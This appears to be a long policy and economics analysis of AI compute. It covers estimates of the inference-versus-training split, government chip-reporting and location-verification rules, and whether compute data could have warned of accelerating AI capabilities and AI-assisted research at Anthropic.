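The newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. If every provider ran a model like Kimi K2.6 as efficiently as in Epoch AI's example, 250,000 H100e would be enough to process them all. But OpenAI's accounts suggest that it alone used about 870,000 for inference at the end of 2025. The leading services must be running much larger models, using their chips far less efficiently, or both. An estimate based on tokens and benchmark speeds is therefore closer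 to a minimum than to a best guess.

### Working back from revenue

Revenue can stand in for tokens when a company doesn't disclose them:

$$\text{tokens} = \frac{\text{revenue}}{\text{average price per token}}$$

The average price per output token is hard to find because customers also pay for input. Some Apple engineers may reportedly use up to $300 of tokens a day. Epoch AI calculates that, with 25 input tokens for each output token, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens at the API prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million at those of Kimi K2.6. For Kimi, that is $12 per million output tokens with input included, compared with a list price of $4 for output alone. Dividing revenue by the list price would therefore give three times the actual number of output tokens.

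At the Opus rate of $60 per million output tokens, $10 billion of annual revenue pays for about 12 trillion tokens a day, including input. Under the base-case assumptions of the token method, serving them takes about 140,000 H100e. This estimate has all the errors of the token method, plus new ones from the price.

Another method uses the company's gross margin instead of tokens. If the margin is 50% and the whole cost of serving customers is compute, $10 billion of revenue means $5 billion of compute, enough to rent about 285,000 H100e for a year at $2 an hour each. A margin of 80% gives 114,000, and a margin of 40% gives 342,000. This range is wide but much narrower than the token method's, because a company can't sell tokens far below cost for long.

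The same reasoning supports the evidence from Anthropic's spending. The company had $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025. At the gross margins of 40–80% that Epoch AI considers, serving paying customers would have cost $0.9–2.7 billion, or 13–40% of the $6.8 billion Anthropic spent on compute. Serving free users would add to this, but research and training probably still took more than half of the compute spending.

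Both versions need two corrections. The first is for free use, which brings in little or no money per token. More than three quarters of Google's tokens came from outside its API business, so an estimate based on API sales would miss most of them. If a fraction $f$ of all tokens is free, the total is the number of paid tokens divided by $1 - f$. With $f$ at 75%, the total is four times the paid amount, but if $f$ is off by up to ten percentage points, the multiple could be anywhere from 2.9 to 6.7.

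The second is for subscriptions. A ChatGPT subscriber pays $20 or $200 a month regardless of use. At API prices, $200 would cover less than a day of work for one of those Apple engineers, so a heavy subscriber may use many times more tokens than the fee would buy, while a light one uses far fewer. Without data on how much subscribers use, an analyst can only guess the average. Prices also change quickly. GPT-4o launched at a price four to six times lower than GPT-4's, so applying an old price to new revenue would badly understate the number of tokens.

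### Comparing the published splits

Consultancies and research firms publish splits for the whole industry, and several put inference at about half in 2025.

| Source | What it divides | Inference in 2025 | Later projection | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | "All compute" | 50% | 67% in 2026 | An opinion article |
| McKinsey | Power for AI | 48% | 60% in 2030 | Its own demand model |
| The Futurum Group | Revenue from AI platforms | 59% | 72% in 2030 | Its own market model |
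| Epoch AI | OpenAI's compute spending | about 50% | – | Reported spending |

These figures measure different things, even though they seem to support one another, and the choice of measure can change the answer a lot. A hypothetical company might have 100 MW of H100s serving customers at 10% of their peak speed and 100 MW of newer B200s training models at 30% of theirs. At the power per chip estimated from CoreWeave and Nvidia specifications, it would have about 69,000 H100s and 48,000 B200s.

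| Measure | Share for inference |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 59% |
| Power | 50% |
| Compute capacity (H100e) | 36% |
| Operations performed | 16% |

All four figures are correct for the same company on the same day. Counting servers would give a figure close to the first if every server held the same number of chips. The last row is low because inference leaves much of the processors' speed unused, so a split based on operations greatly understates inference's share of the company's electricity bill.

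Deloitte states that inference accounted for a third of all compute in 2023 and half in 2025, and will account for two thirds in 2026. Its only source is the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), an opinion article by the chief executive of SambaNova, which sells chips for running models. The article says that training led inference by about 2 to 1 in 2023 and refers to "an emerging consensus" that training and inference would be roughly equal in 2025. It gives no data for either claim and doesn't include the two-thirds figure. It was published on 3 January 2025, so its claim about 2025 was a forecast, but Deloitte repeated it as fact.

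The article also gets energy use wrong. It says that a rack of Nvidia GPUs uses up to 120 kilowatt-hours a day, but a rack of 72 Blackwells uses about that much in an hour. Deloitte's split may still be right, but it isn't based on measurement, so citing Deloitte for the shift to inference means relying on a chip seller's impression.

McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* uses a model to divide data-centre power demand by workload. It estimates 2025 demand at 20.9 GW for inference, 23.1 GW for training and 38.3 GW for everything else. By 2030, it projects 93.3 GW for inference and 62.2 GW for training. The text puts inference at 30–40% of all data-centre demand by then, but the chart gives 43%.

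McKinsey's total of 44 GW for AI in 2025 looks high. If all 20 million H100e sold by the end of that year had been H100s, they would have needed about 29 GW, or 38 GW with cooling and other building loads. Newer chips use less power than H100s for the same compute. McKinsey may be counting equipment other than AI chips, or capacity that customers have reserved but don't yet use. Its split between training and inference could still be about right, but this summary doesn't explain how McKinsey decides which data centres do training, and many do both.

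The Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) puts sales of managed inference at $23.1 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2022, and sales of training at $16.3 billion, up from $3.4 billion. This is a press release for a paid report and doesn't explain how the firm separates the two. More importantly, a market estimate covers only what companies sell. When Meta trains a model on its own chips, there is no sale to count, so a split based on sales is likely to understate training. Differences in margins can also distort the split. If inference sold at a 60% margin and training at 40%, inference's 59% share of revenue would be a 49% share of the underlying cost.

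Epoch AI's estimate of an even split for OpenAI is the best supported, but it covers only one company, and much of the world's compute serves companies with very different needs. A firm that only hosts open-weight models does almost no training. Recommender systems require both training and inference, in proportions that nobody outside the companies running them knows.

There is also a theoretical argument for an even split. Epoch AI argues that a developer should spend comparable amounts on training and inference if it can trade one for the other. For example, it can train a smaller model for longer, which costs more at first but makes every answer cheaper. If inference cost ten times as much as training, a little more training would save a lot of money. The early figures for OpenAI roughly fitted this argument. OpenAI generated about 36 trillion tokens a year, and training a model on 10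 trillion tokens takes about as much computing as generating 30 trillion, because each training token takes about three times as much as a generated one. OpenAI's split in 2025 doesn't confirm the argument, though, because the argument compares inference with training a model, and OpenAI's research half consists mostly of other things.

Projections to 2030 disagree even more than the estimates for 2025. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates current scaling trends for both training and inference compute. Epoch AI's article on a possible compute crunch projects that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size will grow 3.4-fold a year, or about 450-fold in five years. McKinsey expects the power used for inference to grow only 4.5-fold over the same period, so for both to be right, each watt would have to produce about 100 times as many tokens. At the recent pace of about 40% a year, compute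 per watt would rise only about fivefold. Epoch AI's figure isn't a forecast of how much inference there will be, because it assumes that all the chips run models. But most of the difference comes from how long each projection assumes the current growth in chip production will last.

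## Reporting rules and chip location checks

Companies already know most of the numbers that outsiders try to estimate. Nvidia knows how many chips of each type it sold, a data-centre operator knows how many it has installed, a cloud company knows who rents them, and a developer knows which of its jobs are training. A government could collect this information by having companies report it on a form.

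Governments collect little data on AI chips and how they are used, and they publish even less. In November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, released licensing records for chips that the US Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers. The records list nearly 880,000 chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). No outside estimate of China's chips has that much detail about buyers. But the records cover approved sales, not deliveries, and none of the chips had shipped by May.

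| Rule | Who reports | What, and above what size | Public? | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster proposal, September 2024 | Developers and cluster owners | Training runs above $10^{26}$ operations; clusters above $10^{20}$ operations per second | No | Apparently dropped |
| US cloud-customer proposal, January 2024 | American cloud companies | Identity of foreign customers, with no minimum | No | Apparently dropped |
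| US export rule, November 2026 | Exporters | Chips shipped to American-owned buyers in five countries, with no minimum | No | In force |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Training compute, with notification above $10^{25}$ operations | Names of the largest models only | In force |
| EU data-centre reporting | Operators | Energy use and IT power, from 500 kW | Totals only | In force |
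| US energy surveys | Operators | Electricity use | Totals only | Pilot stage |
| Malaysian disclosure plan | Operators | Electricity use and imported chips under US controls | Undecided | Bill expected in 2027 |
| Chip Security Act | Exporters | Location or inventory of exported chips | Undecided | Not yet passed |

The cluster proposal, the export rule and the Malaysian plan could reveal who owns AI chips and where they are. The Chip Security Act would mainly reveal their location. The cloud-customer proposal would have identified some users, the AI Act covers only training, and the energy rules cover mostly electricity. None of the eight would measure how much compute goes to inference. To measure that, a government would have to define categories of use and then ask developders to break down their chip-hours by category.

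### The American rules

The closest the United States came to a register of AI compute was BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the Commerce Department's export-control agency. Companies would have reported every quarter, including their plans for the next six months. As Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) explains, a cluster counted if its network ran at 300 gigabits per second or faster and it could do $10^{20}$ operations per second. At the H100's peak 8-bit rate, that is

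$$\frac{10^{20}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}} \approx 50{,}500 \text{ H100s}$$

or about twice as many at the 16-bit rate. One finished building at Abilene would have exceeded the threshold. A company with twenty unconnected sites of 10,000 H100s each would not have had to report any of them, and smaller sites like these are well suited to inference.

BIS wanted the information to help ensure that advanced models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and had limited risk of misuse. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposal rested mainly on President Biden's executive order on AI and on the Defense Production Act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposal doesn't appear to have gone any further.

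The same seems to have happened to the cloud-customer proposal. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and tell the government when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This would have identified users without counting their chips. It would also have covered foreign customers of data centres inside the United States, which the November 2026 rule leaves out.

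The November rule measures compute in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the number format. An H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The rule's limit of 12 million is therefore equivalent to 758 H100s, about one sixty-seventh of the 2024 cluster threshold. Like the H100e, TPP does not account for memory.

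Under the same rule, chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Exporters must file monthly reports with BIS on those exempt shipments, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The reports include the product name, quantity, destination, end users and every party's ultimate parent, according to National Law Review. Officials could use them to add up the shipments in H100e without guessing at prices or the mix of chips. Together with the licence applications, the reports should give Commerce a good count of legal shipments to those countries from 19 November, but not of the chips already there.

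Information about users will be more scattered. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of a data centre's customer checks, but suppliers don't routinely file these with the government. The main exception, according to Katten, is that a supplier relying on the exemption for recommender systems has to tell BIS who the customer is and how much TPP it gets. This is the only part of these rules that requires a record of what the chips are for, and it doesn't separate training from inference.

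The thresholds could still change. Morrison Foerster singles out the TPP limit and the way linked sites count together towards it as issues for companies to raise in public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

### Training and electricity in Europe and elsewhere

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute, time and energy used in training, and to give these records to regulators on request. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching $10^{25}$ operations, or of learning that it will. By the cost method used earlier for OpenAI's training runs, a run of that size costs about $22 million. The Act counts synthetic data generation towards the total, so reported compute includes some inference done to build the model, but not inference done to serve users. These duties have applied to new models since August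 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

EU energy law has a much lower threshold. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power report every year, and at CoreWeave's 1,472 W per chip that is only about 340 H100s. They report IT power as well as the year's energy consumption, so officials can work out how heavily a site is used:

$$\text{average load} = \frac{\text{annual IT energy}}{8{,}760 \times \text{IT power}}$$

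A 10 MW site that used 61 GWh in a year ran at about 70% of capacity. But operators don't report how many AI chips they have, so officials can't tell whether the load came from language models or a bank's ordinary servers. The public sees only totals for each country and for the EU.

The United States has no equivalent. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. It based the estimate largely on equipment shipments and assumptions about power use, so the estimate can't serve as an independent check on chip sales. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, began pilot surveys of data centres in Texas, Washington state and northern Virginia in 2026.

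Malaysia's plan is more ambitious because it combines data on electricity use and chip imports. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the government wants to know who operates each data centre, where it is and how many GPUs it has. A site that imported 10,000 GPUs but used almost no power would warrant an inspection. The Vanguard USA notes that the trade minister didn't say whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers. Officials would need the models to convert the GPU count to H100e and the serial numbers to trace a missing chip.

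### How a location check works

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual design, in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the signal and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The proof shows which chip was timed.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 of them going each way:

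$$\text{distance} \le \frac{200{,}000 \text{ km/s} \times 0.010 \text{ s}}{2} = 1{,}000 \text{ km}$$

The true distance is usually much shorter because cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and the chip itself add delays. For a limit that holds for any type of connection, an inspector has to use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 1,500 km.

That is precise enough to show which side of some borders a chip is on. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds isn't in Hainan or anywhere else in mainland China. A chip would have to respond to a server in Hanoi, less than 200 km from the Chinese border, in under 2 milliseconds to rule out China. Using several servers narrows the chip's possible location to the area where their circles overlap.

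A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because the chip may be far away, the network may be congested, or the message may have taken a long route. An analyst therefore shouldn't count a failed check as a smuggled chip without further evidence.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal in fibre takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. Even at that accuracy, a check could not reliably tell Singapore from Johor, just across a narrow strait. This matters a lot for counting each country's chips, but hardly at all for detecting smuggling to China.

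A successful check shows that an identified chip was near a server at a certain time. It doesn't identify the user, so it can't detect remote renting, and it doesn't show whether the chip is training a model, answering questions or idle.

Checks can still improve estimates of smuggling, and inspectors don't need to test every chip. If 5% of a company's chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has a good chance of including at least one of them:

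$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

Random checks across many companies would measure how often chips go missing. Current estimates have to be based on a detection rate for other crimes, such as tax evasion.

### Nvidia's own tracking tool

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

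Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold roughly 6.8 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025, so that would be less than 2% of them. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply. Nvidia also hasn't given a start date for the requirement.

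### What Congress has approved

On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 to report an amended Chip Security Act to the full House. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which copies the record of congressional actions, lists the vote and shows no passage by either chamber. The committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* and the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), confirm which committee acted. At least one account wrongly reports that Congress approved the act that day.

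ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version didn't require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and let them count existing security practices towards compliance. The Commerce Department would have had a year to write rules on reporting unauthorised chip movements and changes of end user. CBO lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. These mechanisms would produce very different data, since an attestation is only the company's own statement of where its chips are.

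Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a text passed by the full House with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. By November the Senate version included the Chip Security Act, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). On 3 December the sponsors won the consent of the last lawmaker they needed to keep it in the final package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The package still had to pass both chambers, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

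Eastland writes that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Most AI compute stays in the United States, so even a perfect system for tracking exported chips would not cover it.

### The dispute over mandatory disclosure

The chip industry first objected that tracking might not work. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Supporters can answer the feasibility objection fairly well by pointing to a demonstration on H100s, described by Transformer, and now to Nvidia's own tool. The complaint that the mechanisms are untested is still reasonable, because nobody has published error rates for checks on hundreds of thousands of chips in ordinary data centres.

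CBO expects the government to need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. It also expects companies that would have to supply information, but don't need a licence, to spend less than $214 million a year. That estimate excludes the cost of tracking for licensed exporters, because CBO doesn't treat new conditions on export licences as mandates. Supporters argue that automatic checks are cheaper than inspections, and BIS has few inspectors.

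A former congressman writing in Townhall worries more about lost customers. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under weapons-export rules, and foreign companies then began selling satellites without American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But the United States already restricts sales to China, so that growth is weak evidence that a buyer in France, for example, would give up Nvidia because of a location check. Supporters, including FDD Action in its *Action Alert* (2026), see the bill as a way to detect smuggling to unauthorised buyers, and approved buyers could still get their chips.

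Nvidia argued in August 2025 that hidden controls or a remote "kill switch" would give hackers a way into important systems. Supporters of location checks reply that a chip can prove its identity and answer a timed message without anyone being able to turn it off. Nvidia's tool takes a similar approach. It uses open-source software that can read data from the servers but not change anything, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The data goes to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, so customers have to trust Nvidia to protect it.

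Cloud companies also regard their chip counts and customer lists as trade secrets. A rival who knew both could work out a company's spare capacity and perhaps its costs. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times says most Malaysian operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and recommends that they report to the authorities through a secure, confidential channel. The EU's energy rules already combine confidential reports with public totals. But governments don't always keep such data private, as Mast's release of the licensing records shows. Companies can also fight collection in court. In early 2024, the Energy Information Administration ordered bitcoin miners to report their electricity use. They sued, and the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers.

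The privacy objection is strongest against rules like the cloud-customer proposal, which had no minimum size and would have required identity checks on a student renting one GPU. A threshold removes most of the problem. Renting 758 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each costs about $13 million, so customers above the November rule's limit are companies, not individuals. Data centres may still have to ask smaller customers who owns them, because Katten advises adding up the compute that each corporate group uses. Many data centres probably have some of this information already. Nvidia had earlier told its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49% of new business, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by The Vanguard USA, and partners can't do that without knowing which customers are Chinese.

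## What this data adds to warnings of new AI capabilities

Regulators often treat the size of a training run as an early sign that a model may have dangerous new abilities, which is why the EU AI Act requires developers to report runs above $10^{25}$ operations. But a developer can also get more out of a trained model by letting it work longer on each problem or running more copies of it, and can use other chips for experiments that improve the next model. A list of training runs would show almost none of this, while estimates of chip sales, owners and users at least cover the chips that make it possible.

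### More computing per problem

Many models now let customers set how much the model reasons before acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives one model's scores at several reasoning settings on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, along with the total cost of each test. ARC Prize used two harnesses, which are programs that pass information to the model from one step to the next. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other, designed around OpenAI's own features, preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

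| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Approximate cost | Second harness | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

With the standard harness, the score rises from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, so an evaluator who tested only the low setting would have badly underestimated the model. But the score doesn't rise with spending. The maximum setting was the cheapest of the five, probably because a model that understands a puzzle sooner makes fewer wasted moves. The model also did better with no reasoning than with a little, which is hard to explain.

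A second experiment compared AI agents with people at the same level of spending. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had agents compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. From interviews with two contestants, METR estimated very roughly that people need $2,500 of labour to cut the time by 1%. It then looked for the budget at which an agent's improvement fell below what the same spending on human labour would have achieved.

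That budget was between zero and $3,000, in runs that cost more than $10,000. At the human rate, $3,000 corresponds to an improvement of about 1.2%. The agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so their gains flattened early as budgets grew. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a similar pattern, with gains that typically level off as models think for longer.

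Spending also didn't help less capable models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it retested their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. A developer with more chips can therefore get more from a capable model, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips can't tell how much more.

### More agents at once

The number of agents a developer can run at once is roughly

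$$\text{agents} = \frac{\text{chips for inference} \times \text{tokens per second per chip}}{\text{tokens per second per agent}}$$

Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold in 72-chip racks by the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. The rate depends on how much input text the model processes for each request. At 35 tokens a second per agent, which Epoch AI takes as the slowest speed users would accept, they could run between 14 million and 570 million agents.

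The next table applies the same figures to a developer that uses 100,000 H100e, or 40,000 Blackwells, for its agents. The last column gives the number of chips needed for 30,000 agents.

| Tokens read and written per request | Tokens written per second per chip | Agents on 40,000 chips | Chips for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 5,900 | 6.7 million | 180 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 1,800 | 2 million | 600 |
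| 128,000 and 1,000 | 150 | 170,000 | 7,100 |

According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Even with the longest requests, these agents would need only 7,100 Blackwells, or about 18,000 H100e.

But Claude probably costs more to run than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 sells for 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi. Epoch AI guesses that half of GPT-5.5's price is profit and that Kimi sells at cost, which would make GPT-5.5 about 3.75 times as expensive to run. If the same multiple applies to Claude, 30,000 agents would need up to 67,000 H100e, or 6% of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

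The true figure is probably lower, because Epoch AI's calculation treats all the text in a request as new, but an agent in a long session can reuse stored results for most of it. Agents also spend time waiting for programs to finish. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. That is long enough to write 2,800 tokens, though many decisions, such as running a command, need far fewer.

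So the supply of chips for running agents doesn't seem to have limited their number. On the least favourable of these assumptions, a fifth of Anthropic's end-2025 compute could have run more than 100,000 agents. Anthropic may have preferred to use the chips for customers or experiments, or it may not have had enough useful work for more agents. The 30,000 figure also excludes agents on other internal platforms and all of its customers' agents.

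The number of agents is a poor measure of how much they achieve. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a test in which nine agents worked in parallel for a combined 800 hours, costing about $18,000. They closed 97% of a performance gap in a research problem, while two human researchers closed 23%. This is good evidence that parallel agents can do useful research when a problem has a clear score, but 900 agents wouldn't necessarily do a hundred times as much. METR compares optimisation to picking apples. If agents can reach only the low branches, a second agent adds little because the first has already picked most of the apples there.

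### More experiments

In METR's speedrun tests, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and the agents' tokens made up much of the rest. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, but the result suggests running more agents can quickly increase the need for experiments. Agents are also getting better at this work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

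AI developers already have a lot of compute available for experiments. Epoch AI calculates that a developer with 1 million H100e could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic probably each had at least that much compute by the end of 2025, though they used some of it to serve customers.

How much this speeds up progress came into dispute in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to published findings quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams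 Building AI* (2026) says METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that share is too high. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so their employer has a strong reason to buy more chips for experiments. He uses a simple model:

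$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

Labour here includes work done by AI. Doubling labour speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46, doubling research compute by 1.37, and doubling both by 2. If research compute grew in step with labour, labour would account for 55% of the combined effect. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI accounts for less than half.

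Tadepalli's claim that research compute grew doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because experiments are separate from final training runs. But Tadepalli infers that growth from Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders have no quarterly figures to check it against. Although METR saw internal data on compute, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. So the public can't settle a disagreement that depends on how much of Anthropic's compute went to research.

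### How long the leading developers can outgrow the chip supply

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown, partly by renting a larger share of existing chips. Their share can't keep growing this way for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year, while the world's total triples, have about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five.

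The result depends heavily on how fast the world's total grows. If it grew only 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales suggest it might, the two developers would reach 80% in about three years instead of five. They would have to slow down before reaching that share, because other companies hold long-term contracts for many of the chips, and Google and Meta need their own chips.

After that point, the leading developers could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the world's total also quadrupled. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending on them would have to roughly triple each year. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029, close to a tenth of the world economy. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow this fast only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

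A slowdown in one developer's compute growth is therefore ambiguous, but data on chip shares and rental prices can help explain it. If OpenAI and Anthropic already used most of the world's AI chips and rental prices were rising, the likely cause would be a shortage of chips. If they still used a quarter and prices were falling, weak demand or a lack of money would be more likely. In the first half of 2026, their share was still small but rental prices had risen by about 30%, which suggests that supply can be tight long before anyone uses close to 80% of the chips.

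OpenAI's plans already include some slowing. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, its power would grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold in 2024 and 2025. A slowdown would weaken one of the main causes of recent progress, so forecasts that simply extend the recent trend would need revising. AI could still improve, since developers could keep adding chips at a slower rate, replace old ones with better ones, and find better methods.

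### Would the data have given a warning?

OpenAI's compute grew from about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If such figures can warn of new capabilities, the growth rate of compute should have changed noticeably before AI progress sped up.

AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete, sped up by 40% in October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes the speedup to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

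The compute figures would not have predicted either date. OpenAI's total grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, but the 2025 figure is only 3.2-fold when estimated from spending, so it isn't clear whether growth sped up. Both accelerations also occurred between two year-end figures. A chip count could not have shown that OpenAI was about to release a new kind of model. The figures also didn't exist at the time, because OpenAI didn't publish its power capacity for those years until January 2026.

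The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is a better test, since by then there was more data. The estimates of developers' compute give these increases during 2025:

| Developer | Growth in compute during 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7-fold |
| OpenAI | 4.5-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 4.0-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 3.8-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 3.0-fold |

Anthropic's lead in estimated growth depends on a change in method, because its 2024 estimate is based on spending and its 2025 estimate on power. Using spending for both years gives about 4.5-fold growth, the same as OpenAI, so the lead is weak evidence that the data can warn of new capabilities. A warning threshold of fourfold growth would also have flagged Meta, which was still trying to catch up with the leaders in May 2026.

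Anthropic's spending gave no clear signal either. It grew almost sixfold in 2024 and less than threefold in 2025, so anyone who expected a surge in spending before faster progress would have seen spending growth slow instead. This also weakens Tadepalli's explanation somewhat, although total spending includes the cost of serving customers, and research spending could have grown faster than the total.

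Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers whether the strong results of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, came from an unusually large increase in training compute. If they did, a report on that one training run would have been more useful than any count of chips. METR later found that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so such an increase is less likely to explain the whole period.

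The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. Lorica notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method, and fall to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The evidence for a change is much stronger when Anthropic's unreleased models are included than with public models alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these unreleased models between July and October 2026. Outsiders relying on public benchmarks would have missed much of the change.

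Compute data is more useful for judging how large the effects of a new capability could be than for predicting when it will appear. A developer that discovered a better way to use its models at the end of 2025 could apply it using about 17 times as much compute as OpenAI had two years earlier. It could run many more agents and experiments within days, without buying more chips.

### Algorithms, useful work and delays

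Better software sometimes matters more than additional chips, and it has produced gains that no chip dataset could have predicted. OpenAI reports that changing two settings roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 and reduced the number of tokens it wrote. With a different harness, GPT-6 Astra at low effort went from 17.5% to 98.0% at a little over half the cost.

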